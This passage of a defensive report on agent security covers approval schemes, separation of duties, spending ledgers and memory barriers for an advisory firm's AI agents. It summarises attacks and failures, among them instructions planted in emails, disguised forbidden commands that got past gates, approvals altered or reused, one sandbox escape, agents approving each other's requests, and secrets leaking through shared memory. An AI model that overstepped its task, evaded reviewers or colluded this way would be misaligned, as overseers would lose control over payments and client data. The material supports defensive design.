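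The log can also be wrong if a report is inaccurate or missing. For example, if the mail server sends the announcement but the confirmation gets lost, the log shows no release and the agent may send the announcement again. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend checking the outside system afterwards or giving each request a unique key so that the mail server can detect a repeat.

### Approving a release

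Sometimes the firm wants to share information with someone the information's label excludes. For example, Jane may decide that Nina should see the comparison after all. The system could add Nina to the session's permitted readers, but then everything else in the session could go to Nina too.

APPA approves one call at a time. An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a second model, sees the exact message and recipient and decides whether to approve the call. Sending the message uses up the approval, and the session's label doesn't change, so the agent needs a new approval to email Nina again. It also needs one if it alters the message before sending it. The model can't forge an approval or expand what the authority may approve.

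The drawback is more interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks, each of which requires a trusted session. If the agent reads the email, a person must approve ten actions. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which means declaring it trusted, and then carry out all ten tasks without asking again. This is quicker, but a user who overlooks an instruction planted in the email has approved whatever the agent does because of it.

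Kolluri and colleagues offer no such shortcut for confidentiality. They think a person should judge each message, because whether private information should go to someone depends so much on the situation. A barrier between clients calls for the same caution, because a mistaken change to the list of readers removes the reader check, which a mistaken endorsement can leave in place.

For frequent releases, the firm can approve a program instead of approving each message. One Bench-Corp task requires the name of a new employee's "buddy", which is in a confidential personnel file. A redaction program outputs only the name, and the firm decides beforehand who may read that output. The safety of each release then depends on the program working correctly.

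### Limits by website

Labelling every document is a lot of work, and a browser agent visits pages that nobody has labelled. Google's Chrome instead sets limits by web origin, a coarser unit that is roughly a website's address. According to Zhou and colleagues, Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, which Google's Nathan Parker described in December 2025, restrict which origins an agent can read or modify. The browser can always identify the site, so it can enforce these limits without interpreting the page's content.

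Using sites as compartments treats everything on a site alike, which is a weakness when one site holds very different material, as a webmail inbox does. Zhou and colleagues class Chrome's limits as system-level defences, which they consider generally less precise than controls inside the agent's own program.

Kolluri and colleagues tested labels within a page on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. They trusted the sites' own buttons and menus but hid everything users had written. Across 84 test cases, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals, while attackers diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which didn't require the agent to read what users had written. The approach would be much less useful for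 tasks that do, such as comparing reviews for a shopper.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A system that relies on labels can block a harmless message and, if someone has labelled a file wrongly, allow a harmful one. A person deciding what to share would consider who is asking and why, and a language model can do something similar. Researchers disagree about how much of the decision to leave to the model.

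The case for fixed rules is strongest when someone is trying to fool the model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hold one person's private records while other people ask for them. One defence told the agent to verify the requester's identity and get the owner's consent before sharing anything. With this defence, the agent leaked 2% to 3% of the sensitive items under earlier attacks, but 44% to 76% when attackers presented the disclosure as ordinary shared work. The agent often failed to recognise that anyone was requesting private data, so it never began those checks.

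Shim and colleagues' alternative, FlowSeal, places the check in code that intercepts every outgoing message or edit, regardless of how the agent interprets its task. Leakage under the same new attacks fell to between 0.5% and 2.3%. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 44.7% with the instructions. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, report similar success with fixed labels on agents, tools and databases. Their rules stopped every attack in their benchmarks, and their agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, they assume that agents overstep their task only when an attacker prompts them to, so they don't account for honest mistakes.

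The best case for judgement is that a list of permitted readers isn't enough to decide what is appropriate to share. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent should weigh the relationship between the people, the setting, the purpose of the request and the relevant law. The agent could then adjust how much detail it shares, as well as allow or refuse a request. One colleague might get a document's exact figures and another a summary, while a business partner might get the general findings without the technical details. The paper is a proposal without experiments, but the refusals in the tests above support its criticism of rigid rules. Labels also depend on somebody's judgement. The FIDES researchers, for example, treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but acknowledged that people may have shared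 it more widely.

The two sides differ less than they appear to, since both combine rules with case-by-case judgment. Li and colleagues propose leaving the checks to a separate reasoning engine that combines context with formal rules, because an attacker can manipulate the agent's main model. In FlowSeal, fixed code determines when to check a message, but an isolated model compares the text with the protected records and judges whether it reveals anything. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed them, leakage rose to 24.9%.

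Even with the model, FlowSeal withheld too much. When the owner was willing to consent, it shared only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the instruction-based defences. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

The choice between fixed labels and a model's judgment should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Oil A's unpublished plans should never reach Oil B, so a model's judgment adds nothing useful there, and an attacker could exploit it. Within Oil A's own team, fixed labels would block many sensible messages, and a mistake would do less damage. APPA allows this division because it can use a model as the authority that approves individual calls, while a written mandate limits the recipients the model may approve. If the mandate covers only people who work on Oil A's account, a message that fools the model can at worst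 show Oil A's budget to the wrong member of that team.

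## Dividing a sensitive action and checking the division

Labels and access records control where information goes, but they don't stop an agent from paying a fraudulent invoice. The advisory firm guards against that by forbidding any party to both prepare and approve payments. Merchants and banks separated duties this way long before computers, and in 1987 Clark and Wilson made the practice central to commercial computer security.

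In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri explain Clark and Wilson's argument that a program can keep a company's records consistent with each other but can't look in the warehouse to see whether the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson proposed splitting a purchase into steps for different people. One orders the goods, another matches the invoice to the order, another checks the delivery against the invoice, and another authorises the payment. A false entry by one person should then conflict with something another person has seen.

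Dividing a sensitive action between people works only if they look at different evidence, so an agent that approves payments should fetch the order and the delivery note itself.

### One payment under two forms of the rule

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes a payment made in three steps. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. The firm can keep the two clerks' jobs separate in two ways.

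Static separation assigns the two jobs to different people in advance, so nobody who may prepare vouchers may ever issue cheques. Dynamic separation lets a clerk do both jobs, but never for the same voucher. The table shows how each form treats Tom, a clerk who may only prepare vouchers under the static rule.

| Tom's request | Static separation | Dynamic separation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare voucher 1 | Granted | Granted |
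| Issue the cheque for voucher 1 | Refused, because he may not issue cheques | Refused, because he prepared this voucher |
| Issue the cheque for voucher 2, which Ann prepared | Refused, because he may not issue cheques | Granted |

Static separation is easier to enforce because the system doesn't have to remember who did what. But it can fail if someone changes roles in the middle of a purchase. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who orders goods. His company then replaces his power to order with the power to authorise payments, and he authorises the payment for his own order, although he never held both powers at once. Agents can gain and lose powers many times a day, so the firm should treat an agent as still holding a power until every purchase it began with that power is finished.

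Dynamic separation needs a history of each payment. Sandhu stores this history in the voucher, as a paper form carries its signatures. This is practical because a voucher goes through a dozen steps at most. An account may have thousands of entries, so Sandhu lets the system change an account only as a side effect of a step on a voucher. An agent's payment tool should work the same way and pay someone only when given a voucher with the required approvals.

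Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation was so difficult that it should be optional. Sandhu disagreed, as did Nash and Poland, who gave an example from commercial practice and said systems could implement dynamic separation efficiently. This separation suits agents well because a firm can start a separate session for each step and have the enforcement point sign the voucher with the session's identity.

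Product descriptions can mislead because a widely used access control standard uses the term "dynamic separation of duty" for a much weaker rule, which stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can end the session, start another and finish the job in the other role. An agent can do this in seconds, so a buyer should check whether a product enforces the separation across the whole payment or only within each session.

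When programs make the decisions, Sandhu wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue, with no one programmer able to modify all three. Some people had argued that a single program could do all three steps as long as its programmer didn't use it. For agents, the same limit should cover instructions and tools, so that no one person can edit them for both the preparing agent and the approving agent.

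### Why the rule is hard to verify

Li and colleagues define a static policy by a list of permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and a number of people, k. The policy holds if no group of k − 1 people has all the permissions between them. For a two-person rule, k is 2, so no single person may have all the permissions.

Companies usually give people permissions through roles, such as "Finance" or "Engineering", and declare certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive, but they can overlook a pair. In an example from Li and colleagues, the Engineering and Quality roles can both order goods, while Finance authorises payments. If the company declares Engineering and Finance exclusive but forgets to do the same for Quality and Finance, an employee with both of those roles can order goods and authorise the payment without breaking any rule.

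Li and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of exclusive pairs enforces a two-person rule is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A method that was would also quickly solve many other problems thought to be intractable. A gap is a set of roles that one person may hold and that together carry every permission, so it is easy to confirm once someone finds it. Proving that there is no gap may require searching a number of combinations that doubles with each added role.

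The result is about the worst case. Li and colleagues show how to translate the question into a form that standard logic-solving programs can solve, usually quickly. A two-person rule is also easy to check directly by looking at each person's actual permissions. The advisory firm already does this when it compares a subject's holdings with its forbidden sets.

The direct check gets slower as the required number of people rises. With 100 agents, a two-person rule needs 100 checks, a three-person rule needs 4,950 (one for every pair), and a four-person rule needs 161,700 (one for every group of three). Exclusive roles may still take less computation for companies with many employees and few roles, because the hard verification is needed only when the roles change. One European bank, for example, had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. But agents come and go constantly, and most agent policies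 need only two parties, so a firm should probably check holdings directly and use role names only for convenience.

### What a four-part design stopped

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested separation on agents that can run commands and change files on a computer. In this design, a planner drafts actions, a policy gate decides on each one, an executor carries out only those the gate allows, and an auditor later reviews the record. The gate applies fixed rules without a language model, and the agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the record. If the gate asks a person to decide and nobody answers, the action doesn't go ahead.

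Jing wrote 313 test cases. Of these, 54 are ordinary tasks, 74 are openly dangerous actions, 122 are attempts to get past the rules by disguising a forbidden action, 31 are attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 are cases in which part of the system had broken. The main results come from 117 of the disguised attempts, because the other five could never have run.

| Protection | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Share of 117 |
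|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 98.3% |
| A basic gate that checks commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| The full four-part design | 36 | 30.8% |
| The full design with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox, which limits where a program can write regardless of the gate's decision, stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that got past the four-part design. It accounts for about a quarter of the fall from 98.3% to 7.7%, so the fall is not due to separation of duties alone. A firm that copied the four parts without the sandbox could expect far more attempts to succeed.

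The 7.7% is also a prediction, which Jing made using a model of the sandbox's behavior. When Jing ran the relevant attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) took effect. The close agreement is partly luck, as the model had predicted none of those five cases. Three of them only deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and one was a genuine escape. A direct comparison is more convincing. Switching off the real sandbox changed 45 of 88 attempts from refused to executed, and none from executed to refused.

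The system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. In all six, the gate allowed the task and the sandbox then refused it, because the two had different lists of permitted folders. Matching the lists should remove most of these refusals.

Jing also tested the simpler alternative of telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, judged 150 of the cases five times each. They let through 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the disguised attempts, while holding up at most one of 30 ordinary tasks. A model's five answers to the same case all agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

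These figures make the models look worse than they would with an attentive person nearby. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its answers. Jing applied the same assumption to the gate, so the comparison is fair for agents that run unattended. But the models and the gate were tested on different samples of cases, so the size of the difference is approximate.

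Testing exposed four faults in Jing's own software that reviewing the design had missed. One made the system refuse actions it should have allowed, which looked like extra caution. Another made the record that dynamic separation depends on lose entries when several programs wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of entries with two programs and 31.32% with eight. A missing entry could be the one showing that an agent had prepared the payment it is now trying to approve. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long.

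### Why an approval must name the exact action and work once

The other two faults were in the approvals. At first, the system checked that an action still had the purpose the gate had approved, but not that the file about to run was the one approved. In two of seven tests, a file that had been changed after approval ran and deleted a decoy Jing had placed. The system also accepted some approvals a second time.

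Suppose a supervisor approves a payment of €9,000 to a contractor. If the system records only that the payment was approved, the agent could change the amount or the account number before sending it. If the approval stays valid after the payment, the agent could pay the contractor twice. An approval should therefore apply only to the exact payee, account and amount, and the executor should cancel the approval as soon as it is used.

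Software can enforce the exact match with a hash, a short code computed from a file or message. If anyone alters the content, the hash changes. The gate stores the hash of what it approved, and the executor computes the hash again just before acting. In Jing's system, adding this second check raised the share of approval misuse blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making approvals single-use raised the share of repeated use blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

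*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports the same pattern from scripted tests of several approval methods. Attempts to change an action after approval or reuse the approval always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to a particular action, and always failed when it was. One-time codes, like those banks send by text message, didn't prevent changes to the action, because a code contains nothing about the action it unlocks.

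The approver also has to see what the hash covers. If the agent describes its own request, a person may read "pay the contractor's invoice" and approve a payment to somebody else. The program that computes the hash should therefore be the one that displays the payee and the amount. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, applies this to scripts that build software. An agent may edit such a script, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the text the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

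### Counting who can bring an outcome about

A rule that requires approval on one route does little if the agent can reach the same result by another. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, therefore start from outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a file of passwords. (This is a different Jing.) For each outcome, they look for sets of parties, human or AI, that can achieve it together but would fail if any one member dropped out. Chen and colleagues call these sets minimal sufficient coalitions.

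The table applies the idea to one outcome at the advisory firm, a payment leaving its account.

| Agents at the firm | Smallest sufficient sets | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| A can prepare and approve | {A} | 1 |
| A and B can each prepare and approve | {A}, {B} | 1 |
| P can prepare, Q can approve | {P, Q} | 2 |
| P and R can prepare, Q can approve | {P, Q}, {R, Q} | 2 |
| P can prepare, Q can approve, A can do both | {P, Q}, {A} | 1 |

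The last arrangement spreads the most powers over the most agents, yet A can make the payment alone. An action needs only as many parties as the route that requires the fewest.

Chen and colleagues calculate three measures from these sets. Let X be the list of outcomes to check, and let R be the outcomes in X that the system can bring about at all.

- System authority is the share of the list that the system can bring about: v = |R| / |X|.
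- Authority separation is the average number of parties needed: m̄ = (1/|R|) Σ m(x), summed over the outcomes in R, where m(x) is the size of the smallest sufficient set for outcome x.
- Principal authority measures how much one party p can do: a(p) = (1/|X|) Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over the whole list, where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest sufficient set that includes p. An outcome that p can't help to bring about adds nothing.

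A party thus scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one partner, and ⅓ if it needs two.

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes. OpenAI's Codex has a mode called Ask, in which a user approves certain requests. In that mode it can bring about 597 of the outcomes, so v = 597/599 = 0.997. Of these, 318 need only the AI assistant and 279 need the assistant and the user. The average is

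m̄ = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 876 / 597 = 1.467.

The assistant's score is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. In Codex's Full Access mode, the assistant can bring about all 599 outcomes by itself, so its score and the average number of parties are both 1. Full Access adds only two outcomes. Its main effect is to let the assistant bring about 279 others without the user.

OpenCode, another coding agent, has a Plan mode that blocks its ordinary tool for editing files. This does not change the measures, because Plan mode leaves other ways to change files. A single agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the normal Build mode. The Plan mode of Google's Gemini CLI stops the agent from running commands, which cuts the number of outcomes from 552 to 76.

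The measures also help explain why the sandbox mattered so much in Jing's tests. Chen and colleagues found that agents in Codex and OpenCode could avoid some checks on individual commands. Codex had a sandbox that limited what commands could reach, so it still needed its reviewer for files outside the workspace. OpenCode had no sandbox, and an agent could delete those files without involving the user.

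An average can hide the outcomes that matter most, since it counts deleting a temporary file as much as reading a password. A firm should therefore look up m(x) separately for payments and client files. The results also depend on how thoroughly someone has searched for routes, because missing one can make an outcome appear to need more parties than it does. Because the measures count every reviewer as a full party, a careless reviewer raises the score as much as a careful one.

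### When more agents add no check

Adding an agent separates authority if the new agent can act only together with an existing one, because more parties then have to take part. If the new agent can do alone what an existing agent can already do, it replicates authority, and the firm has one more agent that could misuse it.

Each helper agent in Codex inherits the permissions of the assistant that starts it and has the same score in Ask mode, 0.764. Ten helpers would make eleven parties, but 318 outcomes would still need only one of them. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for reading code, but it can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself, as can the agent that starts it. A diagram showing a planner, an explorer and a builder may therefore suggest a division of labour even though every agent in it has full authority.

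Gemini CLI has an optional AI reviewer that separates authority. In the mode that asks users for the most confirmations, turning on the reviewer raises the average number of parties needed for an outcome from 1.857 to 2.837, and the number of possible outcomes stays at 552. Eleven outcomes still need only one party because they are complete before the review.

A reviewer can also have too much power. In Codex's Auto mode, an AI reviewer called the Guardian takes the user's place, and it can bring about 134 of the outcomes without the assistant. For those outcomes, the firm must guard against the reviewer as well. Eisenach and colleagues avoid this by giving their reviewing model no tools, so it can judge a risky action but not carry one out.

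Dynamic separation would allow agent A to prepare a payment that B approves, and B to prepare one that A approves. Each voucher would have two signatures, but if both agents approve whatever the other sends, either can make any payment. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other". This could happen without deliberate cooperation, for example if both agents are copies of a model that makes the same mistake. Jing's tests didn't cover agents that work together.

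If the same orchestrator starts both the preparing agent and the approving agent, and tells the approver what to look for, it has in effect approved its own request. To prevent this, the firm can bar the requester and its orchestrator from starting the approver or writing its instructions, require the approver to get its evidence from the original records, and bar it from submitting payments for the agents it reviews. The voucher should list every agent that influenced the request, and the system should reject any approver that one of those agents controls.

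### People who approve out of habit

Requiring a person's approval avoids these problems, but only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are probably harmless. Hyrax describes a test behind the same announcement in which people reviewing an agent's commands caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing manual review with its own product, but a decline this steep would be a problem for any firm that relies on human approval.

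Many people stop reviewing an agent's requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. A long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

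Better information makes a sensitive action easier to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoices the user wanted to keep private.

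They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each on requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
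| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing the exact action is therefore not enough by itself. The approval would match what the agent did, but people still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. The last display added a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Its improvement over the full log could be due to chance, because only 20 people saw each display. The evidence that people decide better with more information is stronger, but they also took about twice as long as with the short description.

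Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they made only 12 decisions each and half the requests were unsafe. An employee who sees one fraudulent payment in a thousand would probably do worse. Hossain and colleagues also had software look for these consequences and block the actions automatically. For one agent, this reduced the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Where a program can recognise the violation, the firm should let it refuse the action and save people's attention for cases that need judgement.

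A system can also ask for approval less often. Eisenach and colleagues' system lets agents take actions that it can undo or has confined in advance. For other actions, a reviewing model first looks for a safer way to do the same work, and a person sees the request only if there isn't one. Approving in batches might also help. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read plans much more carefully than single requests. A supervisor could approve a list of 20 payments once a day, provided the hash covers every payee, account and amount on the list.

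### Spending limits that add up

Suppose Jane gives an orchestrator €10,000 to buy market data, and it starts four helpers with a limit of €4,000 each. Each limit is below the orchestrator's, but together the helpers can spend €16,000. Wei and Xiong prove that if each agent can pass on only part of its own authority, no helper can do anything that the original grant didn't allow. This guarantee covers the kinds of action a helper may take, so it doesn't stop several helpers from using the same allowance.

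One solution, used in Eisenach and colleagues' system, is to make each agent lend to its helpers from its own budget. After lending €4,000 to each of two helpers, the orchestrator would have €2,000 left and couldn't lend a third the same amount. Helpers can lend to their own helpers under the same rule, so the whole group stays within €10,000. Eisenach and colleagues have proved that this limit holds for a single round of loans, but not yet for later loans and repayments. Lending can also leave one helper short while another has €3,000 it doesn't need.

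Wei and Xiong instead have all the agents share one ledger. Before each purchase, the system checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step, so two agents can't spend the same money. It must also check and record each read in a single step. If it's unclear whether a payment went through, the ledger should keep the money reserved until the firm finds out. This approach uses the budget more flexibly than lending, but no agent can buy anything while the ledger is unavailable.

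Approval thresholds also need to apply to combined payments. If payments under €500 don't require a person's approval, ten helpers could each pay the same supplier €490 and spend €4,900 without anyone seeing a request. If the ledger adds up payments by task and by supplier, the second payment brings the total to €980, and the system asks a person before sending it.

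## Keeping compartments apart when agents share memory

An agent working for Oil B can learn Oil A's plans without opening any of Oil A's files if another agent has saved those plans in a memory store that both can read. Firms set up such stores so that one agent can use what another has learned. The barrier therefore has to cover the stores as well as the files, and some stores are much harder to divide than others.

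### Kinds of shared store

The table lists the main stores through which agents share information and how a firm can apply a barrier to each.

| Store | When an agent writes to it | When an agent reads from it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Record who took part | Check each message against the people now present |
| Notes that agents search | Give each note the label of the session that wrote it | Check each note before it enters the context |
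| Summaries | Combine the labels of everything in the summary | Allow or withhold the whole summary |
| Learned procedures | Label them in the same way as notes | Check each procedure before an agent uses it |
| Common files | Limit who may write to each folder | Check access where the files are stored |
| Model weights | Choose what goes into the training data | No check on single facts is possible |

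Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

Learned procedures can reveal confidential information, which is easy to overlook because they look like general know-how. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent learns from one scientist's crystallography experiments and saves the preferred methods in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal the scientist's unpublished work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, a system that shares reusable experience between users but keeps personal preferences separate. That division wouldn't protect Oil A, because a tip such as "check the licence register for the northern field first" is reusable experience but also a clue to what Oil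 A is planning.

When agents share files, an agent may come across a secret while working on something else. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests for this by placing private facts in neutrally named files, such as a half-filled loan application called form.txt, in the folder where an agent is working on an unrelated task. It then checks for each fact in the material sent to the memory writer, in the user's own memory store and in other users' stores. A firm could run the same test on its own system to find which step lets a secret through.

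### From Oil A's file to Oil B's answer

Suppose Oil A plans to bid for the northern gas field in March. The plan could reach Oil B like this:

1. On Monday, a session reads the plan, and the memory system writes a summary of the day's work. If the system files the summary under Jane's name and the date, Oil A's label is lost.
2. On Tuesday, another agent reads the summary and saves a note for the whole firm: "Expect competition for the northern field in March." The note doesn't mention Oil A, so a system that labels notes by their wording may open it to everyone.
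3. On Wednesday, Oil B's agent searches the notes for "northern field". Even if the note has the right label, a search that ranks notes only by relevance will return it.
4. The agent advises Oil B to bid before March and saves the advice in Oil B's files. If the advice gets only Oil B's label, nothing connects it with Oil A any more.

To keep the label, the system must record what each new item came from. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) uses the term "lineage closure" for an item and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. Here the plan's closure is {plan, summary, note, advice}, and every member should carry Oil A's label. If Monday's summary also covers work for Oil B, its combined label will rule out almost every reader, so the system should write a separate summary for each client.

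Some systems have a model choose the label instead. In AIM, a shared memory system from Microsoft, a language model marks each new memory as private to one user or public to all. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 672 interactions. The best chose the right label 96.0% of the time and the worst 89.5%. At 96%, about 40 of every 1,000 memories would have the wrong label. AIM's search index applies the labels by a fixed rule, so it will give anyone a secret that the model has marked as public. For client secrets, copying the label from the source is safer than asking a model to judge the wording.

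Copying depends on an accurate record of sources. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested how well their own memory service, MemClaw, keeps such a record. They stored 50 chains of four notes, each derived from the one before, and could trace all 50 back to the start with the correct writer at every step. But their test program entered each note's source itself. An agent that writes from its context may omit or misidentify a source. The enforcement point should therefore list everything in the session's context as a source, as it does when it labels a draft.

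### Asking the model to withhold what it has read

Once Oil A's plan is in the context of Oil B's agent, the firm has to rely on the model to follow an instruction not to reveal it. *GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark published in June, measures how well models do this when many people share one assistant. It contains 91 simulated histories from medical, office, education and household settings. Each history has an average of 223 entries and 13 people.

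Somebody asks the assistant a question at each of 2,218 checkpoints. Of these questions, 728 are legitimate requests, 727 are requests for information that the person is not allowed to have, and 763 are attempts to recover information that a user has told the assistant to forget. The assistant receives the person's identity and the access rules, but not the type of question.

The benchmark combines three rates into one score:

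U(1 − A)(1 − F)

The score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F). U is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers fully. A is the share of access tests it fails, by revealing protected information or by neither refusing nor redacting its answer. F is the share of deletion tests it fails. If U is 0.8, A is 0.1 and F is 0.2, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576. Because the three terms are multiplied, an assistant that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that fails every access test.

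The score may not show what matters most to a particular firm. An assistant that answers 57.6% of legitimate requests and never fails an access or deletion test also scores 0.576. A firm with rival clients would much prefer that assistant, so it should look at A separately.

The researchers ran seven memory systems with each of six language models. One system puts the whole history in the context. Two retrieve passages by relevance, and one of these also attaches the access rules to help the model decide. A-Mem keeps linked notes, Mem0 extracts facts and updates them, and two versions of REMem build a graph of events. The office results with GPT-5.4, given in per cent, are closest to the advisory firm's situation.

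| Memory system | Legitimate requests answered (U) | Access tests failed (A) | Deletion tests failed (F) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| Retrieval by relevance | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| Retrieval with access rules | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |
| A-Mem | 79.2 | 31.0 | 11.7 | 48.3 |
| Mem0 | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| REMem, repeated searches | 59.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
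| REMem, single search | 58.6 | 29.6 | 6.9 | 38.4 |

Giving the model the whole history produced the best score in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and setting, including the highest overall, 80.1 for GPT-5.4 in the medical setting. This approach scored better mainly because it answered more legitimate requests. It still failed a third of the access tests in the office setting. The lowest access failure rate of any system in any setting was 5.6%, but that system answered only 23.9% of legitimate requests.

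Many failures came from questions that didn't look like attempts to get at a secret. In one medical example, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was "the Ortega patient with dermatology" or "the STI chart". The A-Mem assistant marked its answer as redacted but still linked the patient to the STI chart.

Better models leak less. With the whole office history in context, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 69.0% of the access tests, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 19.3%. Models released since June may do better still. But even a failure rate of a few percent is too high for a barrier between Oil A and Oil B.

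### Filtering before the model reads

A firm can instead check each note before it enters the model's context. If the model never receives Oil A's plan, no question or planted instruction can extract the plan from that session. Checking the finished answer protects less, because by then the model has received the plan and may have used it to choose a search or a tool call.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a simple rule for a personal agent that talks to its owner and to other people. Each memory m has an audience, Aud(m), consisting of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation, the memory may enter the context only if

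V ⊆ Aud(m),

meaning that everyone now present was in the original audience. Suppose Jane and Priya discuss a contractor's quote with Jane's agent. The agent can use that discussion later in a conversation with either or both of them, but not when Nina is there too. Something that all three discussed can come up again when Jane and Priya talk alone. Tagging memories only with a user's name wouldn't achieve this, because a memory tagged "Priya" could come from a private conversation or from a group.

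When the system can't tell who is present, it treats the conversation as public and admits only public memories. The system sets a memory's audience from the list of participants and ignores the memory's text, so a planted memory can't widen its own audience. Direct lookups return the same "not found" message whether a record is missing or forbidden, because an "access denied" reply to a lookup of Oil A's northern field bid would confirm that the bid exists.

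In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context, and all 16 cases with unclear or inconsistent participants fell back to the safe setting. Liu points out that the rule guarantees this result if the software applies it correctly, so the test checks the software, not the model's resistance to attack. Some summaries in the agent's knowledge graph still caused difficulty because they combine facts from several audiences without showing where each fact came from. Liu's system withholds these summaries from everyone but the owner.

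The rule sometimes blocks too much. If Jane tells Nina and Priya the same thing in separate conversations, the agent can't mention it when all three meet, because neither memory's audience includes both Nina and Priya. Liu accepts this, since working out who already knows what would require interpreting content.

The audience rule leaves a bigger gap for an advisory firm because every memory's audience includes the agent's owner. If Jane's agent has worked for both oil companies, a private conversation with Jane can bring both companies' secrets into one context. The firm would need to combine the audience rule with the Brewer-Nash check on what Jane and the session have already read.

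Tests on a running service show that a filter can easily miss a route to shared memory. Margalit and colleagues created four teams of six agents in MemClaw, and one agent in each team stored two secrets, one for the team and one for itself. Every agent then searched for all eight secrets. Of the 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 (44%) returned the secret, while 4 of the 28 permitted searches missed it. In a separate experiment with different notes, 80 searches from outside the team found nothing, so a single test that finds no leaks is weak evidence that a filter works.

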